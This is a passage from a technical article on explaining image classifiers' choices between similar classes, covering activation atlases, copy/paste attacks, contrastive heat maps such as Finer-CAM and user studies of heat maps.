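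These results make the less interesting explanation of the ImageNet experts more plausible. Here too, switching off units changes how readily a network gives one answer, and accuracy rises by at most one percentage point when both classes count equally. The results also show that influence can identify units that a network does not need to choose between two classes. However, birds and frogs are not hard to tell apart, and the experiment does not show what the remaining units detect.

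## Snorkel or scuba diver: testing an attribution by pasting objects into photographs

Leino and colleagues did not test whether adding a hard top to a convertible would change VGG-16's answer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on other pairs of classes in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They mapped what separates two similar classes inside InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and chose an object based on the map. They then pasted a picture of that object into photographs of one class and counted how often the network switched to the other.

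### From a million photographs to a map

An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of a network responds to. To make one, Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 up to a chosen layer. Each feature map in that layer has one value at each position in a photograph, so each position gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers. The researchers kept one list per photograph, from a random position away from the edges.

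A standard algorithm then laid the million lists out on a flat surface, with similar lists close together. Carter and colleagues drew a grid over the surface and averaged the lists in each cell. They mapped whole lists rather than single units because the network rarely uses a unit on its own. They compare units to letters and common combinations of units to words.

To see what an average list stands for, they used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the image produces the desired activations. If $v$ is the average list and $h$ is the list that the image produces, the program tries to maximise

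$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

The product $h \cdot v$ can grow just because all the activations get larger. Dividing it by the norms of $h$ and $v$ puts more weight on having the right units active in the right proportions.

Many of the resulting pictures are recognisable as fur, beaches, fruit or printed text, but they are easy to over-interpret. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from natural images. A picture that looks like a shark's mouth is therefore only a hint about what the network does with real sharks, and it is worth testing on real photographs.

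### Subtracting one logit's map from another's

Carter and colleagues also estimated how much each list contributes to every logit. For class $c$, the estimate is

$$A_c = h \cdot \nabla_h z_c = \sum_j h_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j}$$

This multiplies each unit's activation by its gradient and adds up the results over all the units at one position. In the last layer before the logits, the relationship is linear, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. In lower layers, the estimate is a linear approximation. The score for a cell is the average over all its lists, so the map can hide evidence that counts only in combination with something else nearby.

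Two classes can be compared by subtracting one class's logit from the other's. The plot shows this difference on the horizontal axis and groups similar activations along the vertical axis. In the toy car example, the wheel would appear in the middle and the hard top towards the sports car edge. Using logits also avoids the distortions that the softmax caused for the two cars.

For the comparisons, Carter and colleagues selected which activations to plot by the size of their effect on the class. Keeping only the activations that support that class more than any other would discard useful evidence. In one layer, for example, a cluster of window-like activations strongly supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more.

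### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

The first plot shows clear tubes and some bird-like creatures on the snorkel side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba diver side. The metallic activation also strongly supports "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues pasted an object resembling the metallic one into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and concluded that the network seems to use its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks. They call such detectors "multi-use" features because they respond to very different things that look alike.

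In the plot for grey whales and great white sharks, one detector seems to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Pasting in a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Made-up logits show how one detector can do both. Suppose the logit is 10 for "grey whale", $8 + s$ for "great white shark" and $3s$ for "baseball", where $s$ is the detector's activation. With $s = 3$ the logits are 10, 11 and 9, so the shark wins. With $s = 5$ they are 10, 13 and 15, so the baseball wins. The detector supports "baseball" three times as strongly, but the sea and the grey skin already bring "great white shark" within 2 of "grey whale".

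In the third pair, frying pan and wok, the clearest difference is the food. A noodle-like feature, which also supports "carbonara", appears on the wok side of the plot. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score less than the objects in the other two examples lowered the score of the original class. Carter and colleagues point out that this fits the plot, where the noodles are nearer the middle. The plot correctly predicted a weaker effect here, but three objects are too few to show that position on the plot predicts the effect in general, and they don't report a comparison across many objects.

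The noodles and the baseball also seem to work for different reasons. Woks often contain noodles, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set has more noodles in woks than in frying pans. Here the network has learned a real correlation in its data. Sharks do not appear with baseballs, so in that example the network seems to confuse two things that look similar.

### Ten objects, 1,000 photographs each

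Carter and colleagues then tested ten pasted pictures, including these three, on 1,000 training photographs each. The network switched to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. The first figure is the fairer estimate because the second counts the best of several attempts on each photograph.

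OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a companion post by two of the same researchers, reports that the noodles succeed 45% of the time and some objects up to 93% of the time. The noodles' success rate is therefore close to the average for the ten, and low only compared with the best of the shared-detector examples.

A pasted object might change the classifier's answer merely by covering part of the whale, so Carter and colleagues also pasted in patches of random noise as a control. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show whether any object would push a whale photograph towards "great white shark". Pasting in objects from the middle of the plot, which should favour neither class, would have tested the map more directly.

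The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model, that some pairs of classes don't yield an object that works, and that some of the pictures in the plots have no effect when pasted. They also say that adversarial patches, which a program optimises to fool a network, are far more reliable. Each success rate is based on 1,000 photographs, so chance has little effect on it. The larger uncertainty is what the rates would be for objects that nobody had selected.

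### What a successful paste proves

If pasting a baseball into a photograph changes the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", the network responds to something about baseballs, strongly enough to decide between the two classes there. This is stronger evidence than the roof pictures for VGG-16, which involved no intervention.

The pasting test doesn't show that the network relies on the same evidence in ordinary photographs. Suppose only 5% of wok photographs contain noodles. Pasting in noodles could still make the network label 45% of frying pans as woks, but it would have to recognise the other 95% of woks by something else. To find out how much noodles matter in ordinary photographs, one would have to remove them from real wok photographs and measure the drop in the margin. For the shark, one could paint over the teeth, or switch off the shared detector on photographs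 of open-mouthed sharks.

The baseball test also doesn't show that the effect passes through the detector on the map, because a baseball activates many units and any of them might support "great white shark". Holding the suspected detector at its original value while pasting in the baseball would settle this, but Carter and colleagues don't report doing so.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested the first half of that chain, from image patch to unit, on ten units of a ResNet-50. They sorted the patches that most activate each unit into groups. Replacing a patch with another from the same group raised the unit's activation, while replacing it with one from a different group or from an unrelated unit lowered it. They didn't measure the second half, from the unit to the choice of class.

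A failed paste is even weaker evidence, because a network that detects noodles inside a round rim, such as a pan's, might not respond to noodles pasted into the corner of a photograph.

### A traffic light on a bee

The atlas shows what separates two classes across many photographs. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, instead searched for anything that would change the network's label on photographs of one class. They adjusted the internal activations of a program that generates realistic images until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies, wherever they placed it in the photograph. The patches contained coloured circles, so they guessed that a traffic light might work and pasted a photograph of one onto a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

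They call this a copy/paste attack, and use it to check that a patch works because of what people can see in it, rather than some hidden pattern. This is a good check because a person has to use the patch to predict how the network will respond to an object it has not yet been tested on. But the published examples are the most favourable ones. For most pairs, they allowed themselves to try ten natural objects, and they show the six photographs out of 50 in which the target class gained most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

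Casper and colleagues also compared their method with one inspired by the atlas. They generated images that maximise the "fly" logit and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. This is a limited test of the atlas because they visualised only the output for each class, while the atlas shows hundreds of hidden activations and the difference between each one's effects on the two logits.

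### Searching 5,000 pairs

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search. For each pair of classes, their program generates artificial patches that fool a ResNet-18. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 whose activations in the last hidden layer are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any image for which the target class is among the network's top ten guesses. It pastes these into 50 photographs at random positions and keeps the ten that work best. The program found working images for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and his colleagues knew of, including three from the atlas.

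They then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural images this produced, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the target class in at least half of the photographs. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with patches cut from the centre of real target-class photographs, and 10.4% of those did so.

If pasting in a piece of an actual wok, as in the control, seldom makes the network label a frying pan a wok, then another object's failure to do so is little evidence about whether the network uses that object. These figures are also much lower than 2 in 5, but one study measures the share of photographs whose label changed, and the other measures the share of patches that changed the label of at least half the photographs. Even 6.9% may be slightly too high, since the program seems to have chosen and scored its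 patches on the same 50 photographs.

The search found both kinds of error seen in the atlas. Pasting young children into a photograph of a bicycle built for two changes the answer to "tricycle", probably because young children ride the tricycles in the training data. Pasting in black and white birds pushes the answer towards "killer whale", which looks more like the effect of a shared detector. The method almost always failed between unrelated classes. When the program tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural images worked at least half the time. Copy/paste tests are therefore best suited to similar classes, where the margin is often small enough for one object to reverse.

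Even a reliable attack may not show which property of the pasted image changes the label. The images that change the label from redbone to vizsla, both dog breeds, variously contain brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The baseball likewise is round and white as well as stitched, so a plain white ball would have been a useful comparison.

It is also hard to say what success rate a strongly learned association should produce. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) provide a rough standard in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, because they planted the associations themselves. They retrained a ResNet-50 on data in which some photographs containing a fork were labelled "cicada", and did the same with three other everyday objects and classes. The objects then produced the planted answer only 31% to 43% of the time, so 45% for noodles is high by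 that standard.

The same study tested whether pictures of internal units help people find a planted association. For each association, the researchers visualised the ten hidden units that most raised the target class's output and asked 100 people to pick the trigger from eight options. People did better with pictures made directly from the class's output. Guessing an object from pictures of hidden units, as Carter and colleagues did, is therefore unreliable, and their guesses are worth taking seriously because the paste test checked them.

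### Shared detectors in newer models

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINOv2, a more recent vision model than InceptionV1, also has units that respond to unrelated things, and proposes a way to split them. For each image region that strongly activates a unit, the method calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributed. If the regions fall into groups with different contributors, the method divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits, whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's.

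Applying this method to the shark detector could show whether stitching and teeth activate it through separate pathways. If they do, one could test which subunit the baseball activates. If they share a pathway, the detector could not be split into subunits, and it would be better described as responding to one red-and-white pattern than to two objects.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used shared detectors to fool CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. CLIP represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space, so subtracting the list for "dog" from the list for "deer" gives a direction that plays the role of the margin. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons whose effects align most closely with this direction and found words that describe what else those neurons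 respond to. A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes that combined a dog with some of these words, without mentioning deer, and an image generator drew the scenes.

The table shows how many of 100 images CLIP assigned to the wrong class, averaged over three runs. One comparison uses random neurons, and the other uses no neurons but takes the words closest to the difference between the two class names.

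| Image shows → CLIP chooses | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Closest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These controls are better than a patch of noise because they test whether choosing neurons by their effect on the class difference adds anything. It clearly does for dogs and deer, but for birds and frogs the lead over the closest words is within the variation between runs. Most of the images did not fool CLIP. Each was also a new scene, so there is no photograph of the same dog without the added objects for comparison.

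## Blue grosbeak or Grandala: heat maps computed from the difference between two classes

Pasting a baseball into a photograph can show what a classifier responds to, but not which part of an ordinary photograph decided its answer. Researchers usually look for that part with a heat map, which colours each region by how much it counts towards a class. Most heat maps are little help with similar classes, because they cover the whole animal for either class. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that the problem comes from explaining only one class's logit, so they explain the difference between two classes' logits instead. Their main example is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird that has a blue body like the Grandala's and differs from it mainly in wing colour.

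### A weighted sum of feature maps

Most of these heat maps are based on class activation mapping, or CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on these methods. The original CAM, from 2016, needed a network that averages each feature map into one number just before the final layer. Grad-CAM removed that requirement by using derivatives, and researchers mostly compare later methods against it.

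Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the map. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight for class $c$, which is its average influence on the logit:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals replaced by zero (an operation called ReLU):

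$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software then stretches this small grid, often 14 by 14 or less, over the photograph.

If the network averages each feature map before the final layer, the logit is $z_c = \sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c$, where $w^c_k$ is the classifier's weight for feature map $k$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The derivative of $z_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is then $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so $\alpha^c_k$ is the classifier's weight divided by $Z$. Before ReLU, the values of the heat map add up to $z_c - b_c$. The map divides the logit among positions in the photograph, as the table for the toy cars divided it among units.

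The feature maps depend only on the photograph, and only the weights change from class to class, so classes with similar weights get nearly the same map. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights of every pair of classes and found that most pairs have little in common, but each class has a few others with very similar weights. On the grosbeak photograph, the Grad-CAM maps for "blue grosbeak" and "Grandala" are almost identical because the blue body raises both logits.

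### Subtracting the other bird

Finer-CAM replaces the logit $z_P$ in Grad-CAM with $z_P - \gamma z_Q$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so each feature map's new weight is

$$\alpha^{P,Q}_k = \alpha^P_k - \gamma\,\alpha^Q_k$$

Nothing else changes. The method needs no photograph of a Grandala, since the classifier's weights for that class supply the comparison.

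Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for blue plumage and one for brown wing bars. The weights for "blue grosbeak" are 3 and 1, and those for "Grandala" are 3 and −1. The table covers two patches of one photograph and leaves out the constant $1/Z$.

| Patch | Blue plumage | Wing bars | Grosbeak map | Grandala map | Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | Finer-CAM, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
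| Wing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Both ordinary maps are brightest on the breast. With γ = 1, the difference map shows only the wing, which is correct because the wing accounts for the whole margin. With the default γ = 0.6, the wing is brightest, but the breast is nearly as bright.

The reason is easy to see if we rewrite the quantity:

$$z_P - \gamma z_Q = (1-\gamma)\,z_P + \gamma\,(z_P - z_Q)$$

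Before ReLU, a default Finer-CAM map is therefore 40% ordinary map and 60% map of the margin. A region can be bright because it separates the two birds or because it is strong evidence for both, and the map doesn't distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues treat γ as a control that moves the map from the whole object towards fine details. They chose 0.6 from test scores, although their main score peaks at 0.8. Setting γ to 1 maps only the margin, so it is the right setting for explaining why the network chose P rather than Q. It also avoids the problem that a lone logit is less well defined than a difference.

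By default, the method compares the target with its three most similar classes and averages the results before applying ReLU. Since every step before the ReLU is linear, this equals a single comparison with the average of the three logits. An averaged map can blur together different features that the separate comparisons would highlight. On a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest. The highlight moves to the wing when the siskin is compared with the Patagonian sierra finch, to the head with the canary, and to the back with the bananaquit. As in the zebra example from the first section, the distinguishing feature depends on the comparison class.

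Subtracting one finished class map from the other gives a different result from subtracting the weights first, because each finished map has already lost its negative values. Suppose a dark branch contributes −1 to the grosbeak logit and −4 to the Grandala logit. It adds 3 to the grosbeak's margin over the Grandala, so it belongs on the map. But both finished maps show 0 there, so their difference is also 0. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gives noisy pictures, while subtracting the weights leaves the background clean.

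### Small gains, scored against the same rival

To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the most highlighted 5% of pixels and measured how the probabilities changed. Their score is the relative confidence drop,

$$\mathrm{RD} = (p_P - p_P^{*}) - (p_Q - p_Q^{*})$$

where the starred probabilities are those after masking and Q is the class most similar to the target. It equals the amount by which masking narrows the gap between the two probabilities. They also report the deletion score, which is the area under the deletion curve for the target class alone, and a localisation score, the share of the heat map that falls inside a box drawn round the object. The classifiers are linear layers trained on top of CLIP's image network. CUB is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which many papers in this field use.

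| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Relative drop: Grad-CAM | Relative drop: Finer-CAM | Localisation: Grad-CAM | Localisation: Finer-CAM | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 95.3% | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB | 58.4% | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 64.9% | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
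| Aircraft | 53.9% | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Fish | 64.6% | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – | 0.037 | 0.039 |

On CUB, masking Finer-CAM's top pixels narrows the gap by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for Grad-CAM. The gain is small but consistent. Zhang and colleagues also added the comparison to two other CAM methods and repeated the tests with DINOv2 in place of CLIP. The relative drop at 5% improved in 29 of the 30 combinations.

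The deletion score barely changes and is slightly worse on the fish. Zhang and colleagues reply that the deletion curve measures little about a small detail, because it runs until the whole image is gone, and that it does not account for the rival class. Both points are fair, since deleting the toy network's wheel unit also lowered the sports car logit without changing the margin.

The relative drop has the opposite bias, since it favours maps that use the same rival class as the score. On Birds-525 the score is 0.174 for a map without any comparison, 0.198 for one that compares the target with the network's second choice, 0.178 with its third and 0.174 with its fourth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the second choice optimises the score directly. Maps that work as intended should also produce this pattern, because a map of what separates a siskin from a canary needn't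 show what separates it from a bananaquit. Scoring each map against its own comparison class would have been more informative, because a map that finds the third-choice difference should then do best on the third-choice score.

The localisation gain on CUB, from 0.582 to 0.629, shows that less of the map falls on the background, such as the beach that Grad-CAM highlighted behind one bird. It doesn't show that the method finds the wing, because the box used for scoring surrounds the whole bird, and a map spread evenly over the bird would score a perfect 1. A later section covers the different kind of test needed to check whether the network uses a highlighted part.

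The Finer-CAM paper reports that when the classifier is wrong, Finer-CAM does no better than Grad-CAM, which often highlights something other than the bird. It also reports that the comparison adds little when no other class looks much like the target.

### All the other classes at once

Subtracting a competing class is an older idea than Finer-CAM. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's logit backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays roughly constant down to the pixels. They found that the maps for an image's top three classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes picked at random. Their explanation is that the image determines which units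 are active, and only active units can receive a share, whatever the class.

The contrastive version by Gu and colleagues makes a second map for the opposite of the target, such as "not a zebra", by spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes. It subtracts this map from the first and keeps the positive part. On photographs with both zebras and elephants, the new maps highlight the right animal. For similar classes, Gu and colleagues concede that the maps still look alike. This is to be expected, because a single similar class contributes very little to the average of 999 other classes.

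They covered a 9 by 9 pixel patch at the brightest point of each map and measured how far the correct class's output fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 0.371 with the ordinary maps and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. The largest drop, 0.448, came from guided backpropagation, an older method whose maps hardly depend on the class, so this test doesn't measure whether a map tells classes apart.

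Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, compared the prediction with one named rival. They took the loss that training would use if the correct answer were Q, and fed its derivatives into Grad-CAM. That loss is $-\log p_Q$, and its derivative with respect to an activation $a$ is

$$\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial z_Q}{\partial a}$$

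When the network is nearly certain of P, the sum is close to $\partial z_P/\partial a$, and the result is close to the influence on the margin. Their maps highlight the neck for a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, and the roof for a convertible rather than a coupe. The convertible result matches the VGG-16 pictures in the second section, but both findings rest only on pictures. They also made all 999 maps for a photograph of a bull mastiff, and most were much the same. The dog's face distinguishes it equally well from a golf ball and a minibus, so only a comparison with a similar breed, such as the boxer, gives a more specific map.

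Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, weigh the rivals by how probable the network finds them. The easiest way to see their method is to differentiate the softmax probability of the target:

$$\frac{\partial p_P}{\partial a} = p_P\Big(\frac{\partial z_P}{\partial a} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}\Big)$$

The sum includes P itself. Moving that term out of the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial p_P}{\partial a} = p_P(1-p_P)\Big(\frac{\partial z_P}{\partial a} - \sum_{k\neq P}\beta_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}\Big),\qquad \beta_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_P}$$

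The weights $\beta_k$ add up to one, and each is the probability that class $k$ would have if we removed P from the list of classes. Within one photograph, the factor in front changes only the scale of the heat map, as with the two cars. Running Grad-CAM on the probability instead of the logit is enough to get the weighted contrast.

In the paper's opening example, the network gives "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. The contrastive map for the albatross therefore subtracts mostly the fulmar, which has a weight of 0.731/(1 − 0.221), or about 0.94. Blurring the regions that the ordinary albatross map marks as negative lowered the albatross probability to below 0.05, although removing evidence against a class should raise its probability. Blurring the negative regions of the contrastive map raised it to 0.835.

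The rivals can be combined in two simpler ways. Subtracting the plain average of all the other logits changes the map very little, as with the 2018 method. Subtracting only the strongest rival gives the margin, so the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. Wang and Wang object that this ignores the third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported the third choice, the shiny cowbird, even more than the top choice, the groove-billed ani, and only the weighted map showed this. That helps someone asking "why P and not anything else?", but the third class is a distraction when the question is "why P rather than Q?", so the margin is the right choice there.

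Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, later tried the same three options. Their third subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. Differentiating that term gives the weights $\beta_k$ again, so the weighted contrast is the influence on $\log\frac{p_P}{1-p_P}$, the log-odds of the target against everything else. They recommend the plain average for ImageNet, partly because it reproduces Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. That resemblance is a drawback for separating similar birds, but their aim was to resist deliberately altered networks.

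### Keeping only the highlighted region

Wang and Wang tested their maps by blurring everything except the regions that a map marks as positive for a class, or everything except the negative ones. They used photographs for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. The score is the probability of one of the two leading classes relative to their combined probability, which for the first class is $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$. It depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a third class can't affect it.

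Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 trained on CUB. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so neither could win by keeping more of the photograph. These are their results for Grad-CAM:

| Class explained | Regions kept | Original photograph | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
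|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | Positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up | Negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Top class | Positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class | Negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |

The figures are close to the original ones, where the runner-up rose from 0.290 to 0.406 and 0.776. Replacing the hidden pixels with black or with the average colour hardly changed them.

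The second row shows that the ordinary map reveals little about this choice. Keeping only the evidence against the runner-up should lower its relative probability, but instead raises it. This is probably because the remaining regions contain little of either bird, so the network has no strong basis for choosing between them and the score moves towards 0.5. The same effect may explain much of the rise to 0.461 in the first row, but it can't explain the contrastive map's 0.759, which is far above 0.5. When the contrastive map determines which part of the photograph stays visible, the network usually chooses the runner-up.

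Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless call the results "very expected". The contrastive map is computed from the derivative of a class probability, and the test measures class probability, so it should beat a map computed from the logit. This is a fair criticism of the comparison. The ordinary map was not designed to separate the top two classes, and the experiment would be more informative if it included a plain margin map.

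This criticism is less damaging to the contrastive map itself. The test blurs a large part of the photograph, and a derivative can predict the effect of such a large change badly, as the flat function in the first section showed. The rise from 0.288 to 0.759 is therefore decent evidence that the highlighted regions favour the runner-up, but it doesn't show that the contrastive map is better than other contrastive methods.

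Wang and Wang also made tiny changes to every pixel of ImageNet photographs, in the direction of each method's derivative, and the replication found the same main result. Following the derivative of the plain logit raised the logit most, while following that of the weighted contrast or the margin with the strongest rival raised the probability and the accuracy.

The advantage disappears when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, where the top class started at 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. No second class stands out in such photographs, so the weights $\beta_k$ are spread over many classes whose contributions largely cancel, and the contrastive map reverts to the ordinary one. Some features may still favor blue grosbeak over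 Grandala in a confident network, but finding them requires specifying Grandala as the comparison class.

They had more trouble with the heat maps, which had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because the original paper doesn't explain how its maps were drawn. On a vision transformer, a type of network that exchanges information between all parts of the image, most Grad-CAM maps bore no visible relation to the photograph. Because of this exchange, activations at one position can describe something elsewhere, so a bright patch is weaker evidence about that spot. The CLIP network used for the Finer-CAM results is also a transformer, but the masking scores show that its maps do find pixels that matter.

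### Swapping features until the answer is right

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) deals with photographs that the network misclassifies. The method changes the network's internal features until the answer is correct, then maps what changed. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have to differ for the output to differ.

The method first measures how much each position in the last convolutional layer contributes to the prediction by dampening the activations around that position and recording how far the prediction falls. This is an ordinary ablation, although Zhang, Yin and Lee call the result an approximate Shapley value. A Shapley value would average the effect of removing a position over every possible set of other positions.

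It then takes the position that contributes most and replaces its features with features from one of 20 correctly classified photographs. The replacement must resemble the original features, matter to the photograph it comes from and raise the probability of the correct class. The method repeats this until the network's answer is correct or 100 swaps have been made. Subtracting the final features from the original ones and keeping the positive part shows which regions supported the wrong class, and the reverse subtraction shows which regions support the correct class.

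In one example, the network took a cactus wren for a roadrunner. The first map highlights the head, which favoured "roadrunner", and the second highlights the feet, which favour "cactus wren" after the swaps. Unlike Grad-CAM, this method bases its maps on a change that reversed the network's answer. However, the altered features combine pieces of several birds, and real photographs may never produce that combination. The swaps can also include unnecessary positions, since the method stops at the first success without checking whether fewer would do.

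The scores are good but don't test the contrast, because they measure one class at a time. On CUB with a ResNet-50, the deletion score is about 10, compared with 18.6 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). The insertion score, measured as pixels are restored to a blurred photograph in order of importance, is 43.0, compared with 36.4 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). With a VGG-16, another method designed for fine detail has a better insertion score, 39.3 compared with 34.3 for this method.

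### Do heat maps help people?

Few of these papers test whether a heat map helps the person looking at it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a controlled study with 320 members of the public, about half of whom were shown photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. With each photograph, they saw the breed a ResNet-34 predicted and its confidence, and decided whether the prediction was correct. Some also saw a heat map or another aid, but no one saw more than one kind. The network classified a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to fool the network.

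| Aid shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (a search for the few pixels that best support the class) | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 61.7% |
| Three most similar training photographs of the predicted breed | 57.2% |

On dogs, participants were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with no aid, but not with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that visual explanations hurt people's accuracy on dogs is therefore too strong for Grad-CAM. More tellingly, neither Grad-CAM nor the map made without the classifier improved accuracy. Participants can already see the dog, so they learn little from a map that covers it.

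The ranking also depends on the mix of photographs. Without the adversarial images, and with the others weighted by how often they occur, participants who saw the similar photographs reached 82.9% accuracy. The classifier alone, with a simple rule for accepting its confident answers, reached 81.1%. Participants who saw heat maps or only the confidence score did worse than the classifier alone.

Many papers report scores for how well their heat maps localise the object. For Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlation between how well a map matched the box around the dog and how accurately people judged the prediction was close to zero. Finer-CAM's improvement from 0.582 to 0.629 on a similar score therefore doesn't show that people would find its maps more useful.

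All the heat maps in this study explained one class, so it leaves open whether a map of the wing would help someone choose between a grosbeak and a Grandala. The papers on Finer-CAM and feature swapping include no tests with people. Interviews in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of people who use an AI system to identify birds, suggest that such a map might help. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark about ordinary heat maps, and participants wanted maps that pick out a few features, as birdwatchers do. But people may prefer an explanation without judging more accurately with it.

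Later controlled studies have mostly replaced heat maps with comparisons to other photographs. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports gains from matching parts of a photograph to parts of labelled examples. Similar species remained hard to tell apart: with one of the classifiers, 21 participants failed to reject "western gull" for a California gull. *PCNN* (2023) reports better accuracy on fine-grained classes when people see examples of several probable classes instead of only the predicted one. Like a contrastive heat map, these examples compare similar classes, but they let people see both birds and find the difference themselves.

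## Beagle or English foxhound: attributing the margin to learned concepts

A heat map can highlight a bird's wing, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the wing's colour, shape or texture. Concept methods try to show this by describing the network's activations as a mixture of a few visual patterns, which people can inspect in sample photographs. Visser and colleagues use such patterns to explain the margin between two classes. For a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, they calculate how far each of ten learned concepts pushes the choice towards one breed or the other. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so shows that their tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to.

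### Directions instead of units

InceptionV1's shark detector also responds to the stitching on a baseball, so a high score for that unit doesn't show which pattern mattered. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) argue in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that such mixing can undermine explanations based on single neurons. They see learned combinations of units as a promising alternative.

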